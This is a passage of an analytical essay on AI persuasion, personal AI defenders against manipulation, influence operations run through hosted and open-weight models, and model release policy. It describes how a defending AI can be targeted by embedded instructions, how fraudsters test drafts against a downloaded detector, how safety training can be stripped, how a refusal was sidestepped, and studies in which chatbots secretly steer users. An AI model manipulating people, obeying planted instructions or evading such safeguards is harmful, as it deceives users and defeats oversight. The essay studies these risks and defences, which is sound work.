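Some persuaders don't oppose each other. Two fraudsters who send fake bank messages to the same pensioner both want her savings, and the second message doesn't counteract the first. If ten independent scams each deceive 1 per cent of the people they reach, someone who receives all ten has a 9.6 per cent chance of falling for at least one. A warning from the real bank does oppose the scams, but it helps only if it arrives before she sends the money.

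When opposing campaigns try to get people to act, their effects can also add up instead of cancelling out. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures AI gained came from people who already agreed with the cause. If both sides in a bitter dispute use AI to bring their supporters onto the streets, both crowds will be larger.

Distrust grows with the number of liars, whichever side they are on. If a town's residents receive nine genuine warnings about unsafe water for every fake one, they are right to stop drinking it when a warning comes. If fakes rise to 81 for every nine genuine warnings, only one warning in ten is true, and ignoring them starts to look sensible. An honest official then can't reach people in an emergency. In the trial model, a persuader can at worst provide no information, but here each new liar makes honest messages less useful, which helps a propagandist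 who wants people to believe nothing.

Telling people about persuaders' motives may not solve this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people who learned that the chatbot intended to persuade them saw it as more manipulative and felt less warmly towards it. The same disclosure would also make people think worse of a health service that openly uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination.

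Even honest competition takes up people's time. At 14 minutes a conversation, hearing both sides of ten issues would take more than four and a half hours. Gradwohl and colleagues mention that many academics tried to advise their governments during the COVID-19 pandemic but couldn't make themselves heard because there was too much advice. Those governments had staff to read it, but a voter with a job and children is more likely to stop listening and miss the accurate arguments along with the misleading ones.

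Rivals also have no reason to correct a bias that suits them all. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two firms advertising the quality of their products, which may both be good, both be bad, or differ, with the second firm's being better. Competition reveals whether one product is better, because the firms disagree about what they want the customer to think. But it may never reveal whether both are good or both are bad, since each firm would like the customer to believe that both are good. AI companies might likewise compete to expose each other's political slants while all encouraging people to rely on chatbots more than they should.

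## Can a person's own AI protect them from manipulation?

George Hotz hoped for an AI in his own room that would watch out for him. The job of such a defender would be to help the listener reach the conclusion they would have reached without interference, whereas a rival persuader would try to win them over to its own side.

Suppose a pensioner gets a text that appears to be from her bank, telling her to move her savings within the hour. Her own AI could filter out the message before she sees it, check whether the bank sent it, or warn her that the deadline is meant to stop her thinking. If she received a leaflet about a tax instead, the AI could give her the best arguments on the other side. Burtell and Woodside proposed a basic version in 2023, an AI trained to spot deceptive language from another AI and alert the reader. A filter protects her even when she isn't paying attention, but she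 never learns what it removed. A warning leaves the decision to her, so it helps only if she reads it and takes it seriously.

### Could a stronger AI defeat the defender?

In their 2023 debate, Connor Leahy asked Hotz whether he could take an open Llama model and make it completely immune to jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions. Hotz said he couldn't. He thought he could build an AI that was on his side, but not one that nobody could exploit. Leahy then asked what would stop him from building AIs to target Hotz's AI. Hotz conceded that his AI would not be immune and that a weaker intelligence could never stand up to a stronger one. He hoped instead that rival AIs would thwart one another.

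If Hotz was right about weaker intelligences, a person's defending AI has to be nearly as capable as the attacker's. Open models can meet that requirement only if they stay close to closed models in capability. On the most favourable measure, the best open model is about three months behind the best public closed model, and the models that run on a home computer are weaker still. An open model might protect someone from a fraudster who had downloaded the same model, but not from the large company or government that Hotz feared most.

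But defence may be easier than attack, because the attacker has to make a false story convincing, while the defender only has to raise a doubt before the user acts.

### Trials of live warnings

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of a personal AI defender. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which strategy to present to a company's board, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a coding assistant to their files. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to steer them towards a bad choice, such as a fund that paid the broker a high fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private advice but couldn't block or change anything.

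The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with no special training that was weaker than the manipulator, Gemini 3 Flash. It helped least with hiring, where the reduction of 19 percentage points could have been due to chance.

The researchers then ran thousands of simulations, with AI models playing the users, to see how capable a warden needs to be. Manipulators succeeded in 34.7 per cent of conversations without a warden and 13.5 per cent with a warden no more capable than the simulated user. A warden as capable as the manipulator lowered the figure only a little further, to 10.8 per cent. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, was one of the two wardens that best balanced stopping manipulators with leaving honest assistants alone. Wachowiak and colleagues found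 that no single model predicted human decisions well, so these figures are rougher than those from the user study. But they still suggest that Hotz conceded too much, and that a modest open model could protect people from a stronger one.

This supports the case for release, but the manipulators in these trials were trying to fool the user, and Leahy had asked about AIs that target the defender. A defender has to read the attacker's messages, which can include text meant for the defender, such as an instruction to report that all is well. If millions of people use the same open-weight defender, a fraudster can also download it and test drafts against it. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of fraudulent drafts and each draft has an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of ten drafts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and the fraudster can then send that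 draft to all the defender's users. The owner of a hosted defender might notice a customer submitting many drafts, but nobody can see what a fraudster does with a downloaded copy.

Design matters too. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool with an animated dog that barks when an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, detects a manipulative reply. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. People with no protection followed the steered recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for people who saw warnings they could dismiss. In one task, half of the unprotected group chose a worse-rated, more expensive hotel, compared with 13 per cent of the group with dismissable warnings.

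When people had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, the benefit was smaller and could have been due to chance. Teaching people about manipulative tactics beforehand lowered the figure to about 60 per cent, but with only 30 people in each group, this was also inconclusive. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. The successful warnings changed what people did without making them better at noticing manipulation, so people might be just as vulnerable once they switched the defender off.

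*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect, but that effect depends on information a real defender wouldn't have. The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Some saw on screen what kind of pressure each reply used, and could click to see the manipulative words and the hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim.

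The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface based its warnings on that choice. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human judges agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI's answers matched theirs barely more often than they would have by chance. The 78 per cent is therefore probably close to the most that warnings of this kind could achieve. The wardens also had only the text and still helped people, perhaps because they didn't have to name the exact tactic.

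### The cost of false alarms

A defender that treats all advice as manipulation would stop every manipulator but also make honest advice useless. In the warden trial, participants with an honest assistant made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. The warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of job candidates' weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. The added caution was not always harmful. For example, when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, users with a warden often offered only the files it needed.

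Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. It prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones in every 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the warden breaks even when about 20 per cent of conversations are manipulative (35p = 8.6(1 − p), where p is the manipulative share). In the trial, half were manipulative. If being manipulated is ten times as bad as missing good advice, the break-even share falls to about 2.4 per cent.

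An AI that defends its user against manipulation is most useful where manipulation is common or very harmful, such as in messages from strangers who ask for money. It would be less useful for everyday questions to an assistant that is usually honest. If propaganda and fraud become more common after wide release, these defenders will become more useful, but only because people will be in more danger.

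### Labels, warnings and training

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The label in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* was of this kind, and it made almost no difference. Nearly all participants remembered it, but at least 98 per cent of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. A label might do more on posts by false accounts, whose readers often don't know what wrote them, but this experiment didn't test that.

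Disclosing the chatbot's aim weakened its influence, but the disclosure quoted its actual instructions, which a covert campaign would keep secret. A warning may work without the manipulator's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people before a conversation that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this reduced the change in political attitudes by 48.1 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. People's general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so they weren't just rejecting everything a chatbot told them.

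A printed notice could do this, so some of a defender's benefit may come from reminding people to be careful, which doesn't require access to a powerful model. But the participants read the warning just before a single conversation, and people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it. Orchinik and Rand also didn't test whether the warning makes people resist helpful persuasion, such as advice to stop smoking.

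Training people may work in a similar way. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 participants spent about 15 minutes on LLMimic, a game in which they played a language model going through training. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel.

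The game reduced the odds that the chatbot would succeed, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (p = .045). At that ratio, a chatbot that would otherwise persuade 50 per cent of people would persuade about 37 per cent. The evidence is weak, because the result only just passes the usual statistical threshold, no real money changed hands, and Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted. The game also reduced good and bad persuasion alike, so a population trained this way might give less to Save the Children as well as to fraudsters.

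### Changing a belief back

Some manipulation will succeed despite warnings, and the defender then has to correct a belief the person already holds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. A 2025 follow-up by Boissin and colleagues found that such conversations also worked when people thought the AI was human, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines.

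Costello and other colleagues then reversed the experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). When they instructed the AI to argue for a conspiracy theory, it could raise belief about as much as it could lower it. A further conversation that corrected the false claims undid the increase. A person's own AI could therefore correct a false belief as well as prevent one, but the person has to agree to the conversation. Someone who has just become convinced that vaccines are a plot may not want to hear the other side. They also can't easily tell from the conversation whether their AI is correcting or misleading them.

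### Recognising machine-written text

An early argument for releasing models was that defenders would need them to recognise fakes. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles from a headline. Readers rated its versions of propaganda as slightly more trustworthy than the human originals. The best existing detectors could tell Grover's articles from real news with 73 per cent accuracy, but a detector built from Grover reached 92 per cent. Imperfections in how a model picks its words leave traces, and the Grover-based detector was the best at finding Grover's. The researchers concluded that publishing strong generators was important for defence, and planned to release Grover.

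That argument is weaker now. The detector was an earlier copy of Grover, trained on 5,000 examples of Grover's writing. A defender today faces many models, including privately altered ones, and may have few known examples from any of them. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy; in the company's tests it had recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written text. Later detectors do better on unedited text, but rewording can defeat many of them.

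Developers can also hide a statistical signature in a model's text, as Burtell and Woodside mention, but someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Honest people now write with AI too, so even if the pensioner knew that a chatbot had written the message, it could still have come from her bank.

### Does openness favour the defender?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it enables. They argued that it depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and spread it easily. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the developer can write a fix and send it to every computer. They warned against assuming the same holds for AI.

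Persuasion does poorly on most of these tests. Releasing a model gives small fraud rings a tool they couldn't steal, and attackers are better placed than defenders to use it, because fraudsters work at it full time and most of the people they write to have never installed a language model. There is no fix for human credulity, and even with the best live warnings, manipulators still succeeded in nearly a third of conversations.

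Getting the defence to everyone is the hardest part. Each person has to install a defender, keep it running and act on its warnings, and the people who do so may be those who need it least. Phone makers and email companies could solve this by switching a defender on for everyone, much as they already filter spam, but the companies would then decide what it lets through.

### Who would run the defender?

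A defender has to read everything its user reads, including messages from their doctor and family. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that it should be separate from the chatbot it watches, and they chose an open-weight model partly so that people could eventually run it at home. Their model has 70 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 35 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. If wardens as small as Gemma 3 4B work as well with people as they did in simulation, memory would largely stop being an obstacle, and open release would clearly offer more privacy than any hosted service could.

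Most people would probably still use whatever defender came with their phone. The company that supplied it could leave its own assistant's slant unflagged, or mark criticism of the company as manipulation, and the user would be back under the control that Hotz wanted to escape. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, describes an assistant so useful that people let it summarise the news and filter what they see, until they can't easily leave it. The post also describes groups that fear manipulation by outsiders and each adopt filters that admit only their own views, which would shut out disagreement just as a propagandist would. Someone who runs an open model at home avoids the supplier's control, but still inherits any slant from the model's training.

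Even a loyal and capable AI defender sees only what reaches its user. It might warn her about a stranger's pushy message, but it has little evidence for judging a friendly comment under a news story. The comment may be harmless in itself and manipulative only because the same person posted it from 500 invented accounts. The company that runs the website can compare when the accounts were created and where they log in from, but a defender on one person's laptop can't.

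## How have states and hostile groups used widely available AI to influence people?

Since 2024, AI companies and social networks have regularly reported on the propagandists they catch. Most of the known cases involve hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 2026, American officials also described campaigns that used open-weight models.

Investigators often rate such campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. A Category One campaign stays within a single community on one platform, and campaigns in higher categories reach more of the public. The scale measures how far material travelled, so a campaign can score highly without changing anyone's mind. OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, covered five operations, none above Category Two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*. Some operators had posted the chatbot's system messages by mistake.

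### Russian and Iranian operations on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a case about Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram channel. According to Dagens, the network's users wrote requests in Russian and received posts and comments in English and Spanish that praised Russia and accused Western countries of interference. They also drafted a plan for elections in several African countries that included online campaigns, networks of local supporters and public events. OpenAI blocked the accounts. The plan is evidence of what Rybar wanted to do, but not that anyone carried it out.

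A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 went much further, mostly without AI. Its operators ran a think tank called the Social Research Center to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence local politics. They recruited local people who interviewed experts and wrote reports without knowing they were working for Russians, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. These employees wrote most of the centre's original material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

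In one of these reports, the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one school held an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted.

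This is weak evidence of what AI adds. The crucial step was impersonating an official body, which swindlers could do long before chatbots existed. The operators' reports are also unreliable, because the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with and asked ChatGPT to help find such events.

The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to real news outlets. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026, under the names of seven invented Western journalists. OpenAI thought the work looked like that of a hired company. It also found that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that used fake accounts. This fits the earlier evidence that getting attention is the hard part, since an outlet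 that publishes an article already has readers.

### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Who used Claude | What they used it for | Scale | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Pro-Russian material for a local radio station | Daily broadcasts | Four |
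| A French advertising agency | Slanted news for invented outlets | About 70 websites, at least 8,913 articles | Two |
| A Turkish technology company | A system for targeting voters in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles and broadcast scripts | One post had about 2,000 views; other text went on air | Not given |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, and state messages disguised as independent opinion | Material in six languages | Three |
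| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news favouring a party that had lost power | At least 300 false stories | Three |
| An exiled Iranian opposition movement | Impersonating an activist, profiling people inside Iran | Data from over 500 social media channels | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Posts imitating spontaneous support for the government | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Attacks on the Muslim Brotherhood, testimony for the United Nations | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |

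Most of this material drew little or no response from real people. The operations that reached the most people already had a radio or television station to broadcast what Claude wrote. Anthropic stopped several of the others before they could build an audience, so their poor results don't prove they would have failed.

These groups mostly gained extra labour. The coordinator in the Central African Republic even used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. None of the nine operations used Anthropic's most capable models, so a group that lost access to Claude could probably do much the same work with a good open-weight model.

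The Iranian opposition group's use of AI was the closest to the conversations in which AI did so well in experiments. The group had Claude copy an activist's writing style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then discuss politics with his contacts while pretending to be him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic doesn't report whether their opinions changed.

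### Agents built on open-weight models

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Iran, China and two Israeli companies had run influence campaigns with agents, which are AI systems that can operate software and complete tasks by themselves. The article's main sources, unnamed American officials and security researchers, said the operators built the agents from Chinese open-weight models and in most cases turned off the safeguards (reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, 2026). Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts, wrote posts and coordinated their messages with very little human help, though the results were crude.

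The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted memes and anti-Republican opinions. They had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes what is almost certainly the same network, with the same tactics and about 79,400 followers. On Meta's platforms, the network had 31 Instagram accounts and 4 Facebook accounts. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the audience's size is not evidence that agents achieved anything new. Meta mentions some AI-generated content in this case, but no agents or particular model. Elsewhere in the report, Meta says it has not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale.

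IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, admitted buying about 10,000 social media accounts and having agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek operate roughly 1,000 of them before Israel's October election. Some accounts posted in favour of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others against him. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, denied running an influence campaign and called the project research into how people could misuse such models, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*.

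Okaz reports that the company acknowledged its accounts had little success engaging users. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, the model chose topics and wrote posts on its own, and Meta's automated systems removed most of the accounts.

If Sellek's account is accurate, this was a rare field test of using an open-weight model to produce propaganda without supervision, and the model did badly. But a company accused of covert propaganda has good reason to play down its success. Someone trying to win an election would also choose topics carefully and argue for only one side.

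The Times connected the other Israeli campaign to a commercial operation described in Meta's report. The operation had 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, and about 248,000 accounts followed it on Instagram. It used AI to write many comments that made its main accounts look popular. Meta says the operation sent its requests through an AI platform's API, which lets software use a model running on someone else's computers. Whoever hosted the model could therefore have blocked the operation's access, even if the model was open-weight.

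### How investigators catch them

The owner of a hosted model can catch an influence campaign while people are still preparing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) announced a ban on accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which then found Instagram accounts for invented analysts and journalists, with AI-generated videos of them speaking. The network had spent about $6,400 on advertising and had only about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram.

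Records of what people asked a model can also connect activities that look unrelated from outside. One ChatGPT user wrote both social media comments attacking a Chinese dissident and anti-American articles that appeared in Latin American newspapers. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said the company could not have linked the two without seeing how the person had used its AI (Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways*). The Russians behind the false think tank exposed themselves similarly when they asked ChatGPT to write up their work for their superiors.

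Bans and refusals are less effective than these successes suggest. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), Anthropic stopped an operation in 2025 linked to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before. Claude refused to help the coordinator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. The coordinator instead attributed the accusations to anonymous sources.

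When a propagandist uses a downloaded model, investigators have no record of the requests, but the propagandist still has to post the output somewhere. Every influence network in Meta's report used generative AI in some form, and Meta says it identified them by their behaviour, their technical traces and the links between accounts. This detection doesn't depend on which model wrote the text, so it should also work against networks that use open-weight models. Meta expects defenders to keep this advantage for a while, but not indefinitely.

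Social media platforms usually detect these operations after some people have seen the posts, and they can detect only what happens on their own services. If the Iranian operation behind the invented journalists had used a downloaded model, OpenAI would have had no record of the articles or the pitches. Investigators might still have become suspicious, because Instagram's information placed one supposedly American writer's account in Iran, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) reports. But they would have found it much harder to link all seven journalists to the same operation.

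### What the known cases leave out

The published cases can't show which kind of model propagandists use more. Suppose there are 20 operations on hosted models and 100 on open-weight models. If investigators catch half of the hosted operations and a tenth of the open-weight ones, they will report ten of each, even though the open-weight operations are five times as common. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical.

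OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to hosted models, so they also have a commercial interest in showing that hosting helps them catch abuse. Journalists, Meta and outside researchers have confirmed parts of their findings, but nobody publishes an equally detailed list of the operations that owners of hosted models failed to notice.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, revealing a case that no model owner or social network had made public. According to Lawfare, the company's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles of people and generates false personas. The documents cover operations aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. They also show that GoLaxy gathered information on American lawmakers and created profiles that might serve later espionage or influence campaigns,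 according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). The documents show what GoLaxy built and planned, but not whether it changed anyone's opinion.

The GoLaxy case also shows that releasing models is only partly to blame for what powerful states do. A government that can pay for a system like this can probably also build or steal a suitable model. GoLaxy would still have its data, accounts and staff if nobody had ever published a model's weights.

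### More propaganda, but not necessarily more influence

AI clearly helps propagandists produce more. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that it can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as a separate and unsettled question. Most of the figures in these reports are counts of articles, accounts and followers, which don't show whether anyone was persuaded, since a follower may be another false account or someone who likes the memes and ignores the politics.

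The best field evidence on propaganda production comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. These results don't show whether more people read the articles.

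Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the investigations firm Graphika, found that AI had mainly made influence operations faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. Similarly, AI improved Iran's influence operations during the 2026 war but did not fundamentally change its strategy, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026).

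None of these campaigns had a control group, and most used AI to write posts and articles rather than to hold the long conversations that were so persuasive in experiments. Their weak results are good evidence that mass-produced text rarely attracts an audience by itself, but not that AI conversations would also fail.

Influence campaigns can target officials rather than public opinion. The false event in Peru provoked a politician in Poland without persuading many people of anything. The person linked to the Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on UN investigators, though Anthropic could not confirm that all of this material reached its intended audience. A campaign like this could succeed by misleading a few officials, and opinion polls would not detect that effect.

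### The forecast of AI swarms

Some researchers expect the next generation of influence operations to be swarms, in which hundreds or thousands of AI-controlled personas work towards a common aim. Each persona would have its own history and memory. It would join a community, talk about ordinary things, and bring up politics when the moment seemed right. The swarm would track which messages got a response and adjust its other messages accordingly. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, thinks such personas could operate across several platforms and election cycles, and that a small operation could run on one laptop. He expects operators to prefer open-weight models because the owner of a hosted model could detect and stop them.

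Unlike most earlier fake accounts, a swarm of AI personas could hold a separate conversation with each person it contacted. The personas could also seem more independent of one another, for example by disagreeing about football while agreeing about a candidate.

A swarm would also be harder to detect. Anthropic noticed the French agency's network partly because its websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A swarm that varied its wording and timing would leave fewer clues like that.

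Parts of this already exist. The Iranian opposition group shared an agent that kept instructions and approved sources in its memory, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. IntelEye's agents ran about 1,000 accounts and chose what to say. But those accounts attracted little interest, and the Iranian network with a real following had only 35 accounts on Meta's platforms. Nobody has publicly documented a swarm that kept a large audience's trust for months.

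Swarms also need accounts, and a model can't supply all of them by generating text, but there is already a market for them. Meta found about 575,000 mostly inactive accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. The forecast becomes more plausible if accounts stay cheap, but a thousand convincing personas may cost more than they are worth if platforms make each account expensive to create and keep.

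### Who gains most from release?

Releasing a model for download most helps operators who can run a model but couldn't build or steal one, and who would be refused or banned by a hosted service. Major states gain relatively little because they have engineers, intelligence services and money to hire people. Russia's most successful known operation on ChatGPT depended mainly on unwitting human employees. Downloaded models still save these states work and keep their plans off an American company's computers. Such models are more useful to Iran, because Anthropic blocks access to Claude from there and the Iranian propagandists had to disguise their location.

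Small states gain more from open-weight models than large ones do. They may lack people who can write convincingly in a dozen languages, and a model can do much of that writing. But a small state with money can already hire a contractor, so releasing a model openly mainly makes that state's campaigns cheaper.

Domestic parties and their supporters gain even more, since they know the local arguments and don't have to pretend to come from the country. One person in Bangladesh produced hundreds of false stories, and one person in Kenya could pose as many people. For domestic groups, release mostly adds the ability to deceive the public without risking a ban.

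Among political operators, contractors probably gain the most from widely available models, because they have the skills to run and alter a large model but few could afford to train one from scratch. They can also spread the cost over many clients. The French agency took whichever political side its clients paid for and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. This weakens the hope that rival persuaders will expose one another, because they may share a supplier.

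Widely available AI also helps people who oppose hostile governments, as supporters of wide release hope, but some of these people deceive the public too. Meta removed a network linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria that urged support for Ukraine's military and warned of Russian influence in Europe. The network used fake journalists and websites that mixed ordinary news with propaganda, and about 500 accounts followed it on Instagram.

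Criminals may gain more from widely available AI than any political group, because they don't need to change public opinion. A fraudster who sent a million messages and took £500 from one recipient in 10,000 would make £50,000 from 100 victims. A political campaign that won over 100 people in a million would almost never affect an election. Fraudsters can also tell which messages work by counting the money, whereas propagandists often have to guess.

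Hostile groups already use AI widely. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Meta acted against a gift-card fraud that ran more than 500,000 accounts and pages and used AI-generated posts to find victims. If such groups move to downloaded models, OpenAI will no longer be able to see what they do with AI, but they will still need accounts, payments and internet connections. In a joint operation in May 2026, Meta removed scammers' accounts, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, and Thai police arrested 63 people.

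## What can restrictions on AI achieve, and whose power do they increase?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). If people had downloaded the models, they could have kept using their copies.

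The main attraction of restricting AI is that the power to switch a model off could stop a fraud ring in the middle of a campaign. The same power let one government department cut off every customer in the world, including those who had done nothing wrong. Any limit on who may have persuasive AI gives someone the power to decide the exceptions.

### Which mistakes can people undo?

The owner of a hosted model can publish it later, but nobody can recall a model once it is published. Download sites can delete the file, but people can still pass copies to one another (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). Even a limited release can become a general one. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but they soon leaked.

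Built-in safeguards don't solve this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, notes that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. An attacker can get the model to write those examples. Most people lack the skill to do this, but one competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

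The case for waiting is strong when nobody knows what a model will do, because release is permanent. Suppose that publishing a model would do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm a year for ten years, with equal probability. The average value of publishing it at once is zero. If a government waits a year, learns the answer and allows publication only if the model is beneficial, the average is 45 units, which is half of the 90 units of good that a beneficial model would do in the remaining nine years.

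Supporters of release reply that control may be as hard to undo as release. The calculation assumes that whoever controls the model will give it up when the evidence favours release. If there is instead a one-in-three chance that the controller refuses and does 10 units of harm a year for the remaining nine years, the average value of waiting is ⅔ × 45 − ⅓ × 90 = 0, no better than publishing at once.

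In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies, Commey (2026) observes that a company keeps its subscription revenue and usage data whether or not its restrictions delay any attacker. It may therefore restrict access to its model more than the public interest requires. A company may also restrict too little, when it publishes a model to undercut a rival and other people are harmed by its misuse. Commey allows for lasting losses from control, such as political capture, but sets them to zero in the main calculation.

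A published model can't be recalled, whereas restrictions may or may not entrench control, depending on a country's institutions. The case for waiting to publish is fairly strong in a country with independent courts and several AI companies. It is much weaker where one government directs every supplier and can use their assistants to persuade people that it should keep that control.

### The marginal-risk test

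Kapoor and colleagues argue that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do, an amount they call marginal risk. They propose six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of how much harm open models add.
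5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of the seven misuse studies they checked against these steps were incomplete. One was *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), which compared the cost of using AI with that of hiring propagandists. Musser took wages and workloads from reports about Russian "troll farms", whose staff earned roughly $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost was about 44 cents a post. A language model could write a post for between 0.05 and about 2.5 cents.

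Most propagandists would still want a person to check the text. Each usable post then costs as much as generating and checking one draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable. If checking is five times as fast as writing, it costs 8.8 cents per draft, compared with 44 cents to write a post. If generating a draft costs one cent and three quarters of drafts are usable, each usable post costs (8.8 + 1) / 0.75, or about 13 cents. A campaign of 100,000 posts would cost about $13,000 instead of the $44,000 it would cost to have people write them.

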